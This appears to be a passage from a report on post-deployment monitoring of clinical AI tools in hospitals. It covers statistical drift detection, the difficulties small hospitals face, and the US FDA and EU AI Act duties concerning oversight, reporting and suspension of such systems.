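Few hospitals appear to continuously monitor their AI's recommendation rates, though there doesn't seem to be a published count. AMIA's *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, a summary of a conference panel, states that few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring, but gives no numbers. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure counts products, so a hospital could still be monitoring a tool whose maker had no plan.

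Guidance on maintaining and monitoring clinical AI is much more common than the practice. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasised maintenance and monitoring. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan at their interviewees' institutions, even at large academic centres. They recruited interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, so the sample doesn't represent hospitals in general.

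This is partly because most health systems don't have the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring, according to IHI, which also reports that no off-the-shelf product can do all of it. IHI recommends, at minimum, a fixed review schedule, a list of metrics to report, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep the tool.

Small hospitals also have too few admissions to detect shifts quickly. Take a hospital with ten admissions a day and the same 14% flag rate as in Boston. If its CUSUM gives one false alarm a year, detecting a rise to 17% would take about ten weeks on average, compared with four days in Boston. The hospital flags only about ten patients a week, so a review of 120 charts would cover 12 weeks of alerts. At ten minutes a chart, four such reviews would take 80 hours a year, the same as in a hospital 40 times the size. An alarm that goes off when no patients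 are flagged would have to wait more than four days to keep false alarms down to one a year.

Such a hospital should focus on checks that don't depend on patient numbers, such as those for missing scores and changed versions, and get statistical monitoring from an organization with more data. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools and reports back to each hospital. Vendors could do the same for their customers, and Fang and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. Pooled data would quickly reveal a faulty new version, but would not reveal a broken laboratory feed at one small hospital.

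Hospitals may also have a reason not to look for harms caused by AI, since Owens and colleagues argue that institutions aren't always liable for harms they claim not to have known about. Joyce and colleagues propose legal protection for hospitals that share information about AI safety events. This would make reporting a fault less risky, but it wouldn't fund the staff needed to find one.

### Rules in the United States

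Federal duties depend largely on whether the software is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the device rules:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
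3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

A sepsis model may well meet the first condition, because the FDA generally doesn't treat occasional vital signs as a pattern. It probably fails the fourth, because the FDA considers clinicians facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. In one of its examples, the FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements for software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but still oversees the same software when it predicts an event within 24 hours. By this reasoning, a model that updates every 15 minutes to prompt early sepsis treatment is a device. However, the guidance is not legally binding.

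Reminders for preventive care usually fall outside the device rules if they meet all four conditions. The lead-test reminder that failed unnoticed in Boston would probably be exempt today. Many administrative systems are also outside the FDA's authority, according to Joyce and colleagues.

Most federal duties for medical devices fall on the manufacturer. The FDA can require monitoring for a particular device, but it has no general rule requiring continuous monitoring of every AI device's outputs. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to plan for monitoring an AI device's performance after release. Hospitals have a narrower duty. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If a device may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer, or to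 the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown.

Once the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes to its device without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. A hospital's model may therefore change several times under one authorisation, so the hospital needs the vendor's notices of new versions to keep its baseline valid.

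The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint guidance in September 2025. The voluntary guidance recommends monitoring AI tools after deployment and reporting safety events confidentially. According to Joyce and colleagues, its definition of a safety event includes unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses, so a confirmed malfunction would count even if nobody was harmed.

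Neither the FDA nor the Joint Commission tells hospitals which control chart or threshold to use. A National Institute of Standards and Technology report (NIST, 2026) records repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI after deployment.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, here the hospital.

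| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it may present a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

Article 14 mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Halting sepsis alerts is hardly safe unless clinicians know about it and a fallback begins.

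Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to consider that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health or safety must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A confirmed fault that suppresses sepsis alerts would probably meet this standard, but a single control-chart alarm seldom would, since most such alarms can be false. The article has no explicit exception for a faulty system that still does more good than the fallback, so a hospital with such a system should document its reasoning and contact the authority early.

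Article 72 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe a monitoring metric. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that providers of medical AI track the distribution of outputs, among other things, and that contracts divide the monitoring between provider and hospital.

None of these duties applies to AI medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Manufacturers must already follow the EU's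 medical device law, which requires surveillance after a product goes on sale.

The duties could shrink before they take effect. The amendment lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to products whose own laws give equal protection. Those articles cover the stop function but not the hospital's duty to monitor and suspend. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) goes further and would amend the AI Act's list of product laws as part of a reform of device rules. If medical devices moved to the part of the list that now covers machinery, most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

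### Automatic suspension and regulated changes

None of these US federal or EU rules requires a system to suspend itself. The AI Act comes closest, but it requires only that people can stop a system and that the hospital suspends it when there is reason to suspect a risk. A circuit breaker can carry out the suspension, but people are still responsible for notification. US states are also passing their own health AI laws, which a hospital has to check separately.

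Automatically suspending the system should not normally count as a regulated change to the product. A hospital that hides alerts has stopped using part of a device without altering it, so it needs no new FDA authorisation. A vendor that goes back to a version the FDA has already authorised shouldn't need new authorisation either. A retrained model may need it if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no change control plan covers it. A vendor that switches off or repairs the device at its customers' sites to reduce a risk to health generally has to report this to the FDA within ten working days.

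The same distinction affects older products in the EU, which exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. An automatic suspension doesn't change the design, and returning to an earlier version that was lawfully on sale most likely doesn't either. Retraining the model could end the exemption. The law firm Cooley notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

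Because of this exemption, a hospital with an older model may never gain a legal right to a stop function and will have to negotiate one with the vendor. It should also be careful about repairing a purchased model without the vendor. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the vendor's duties, including the monitoring that Article 72 requires.
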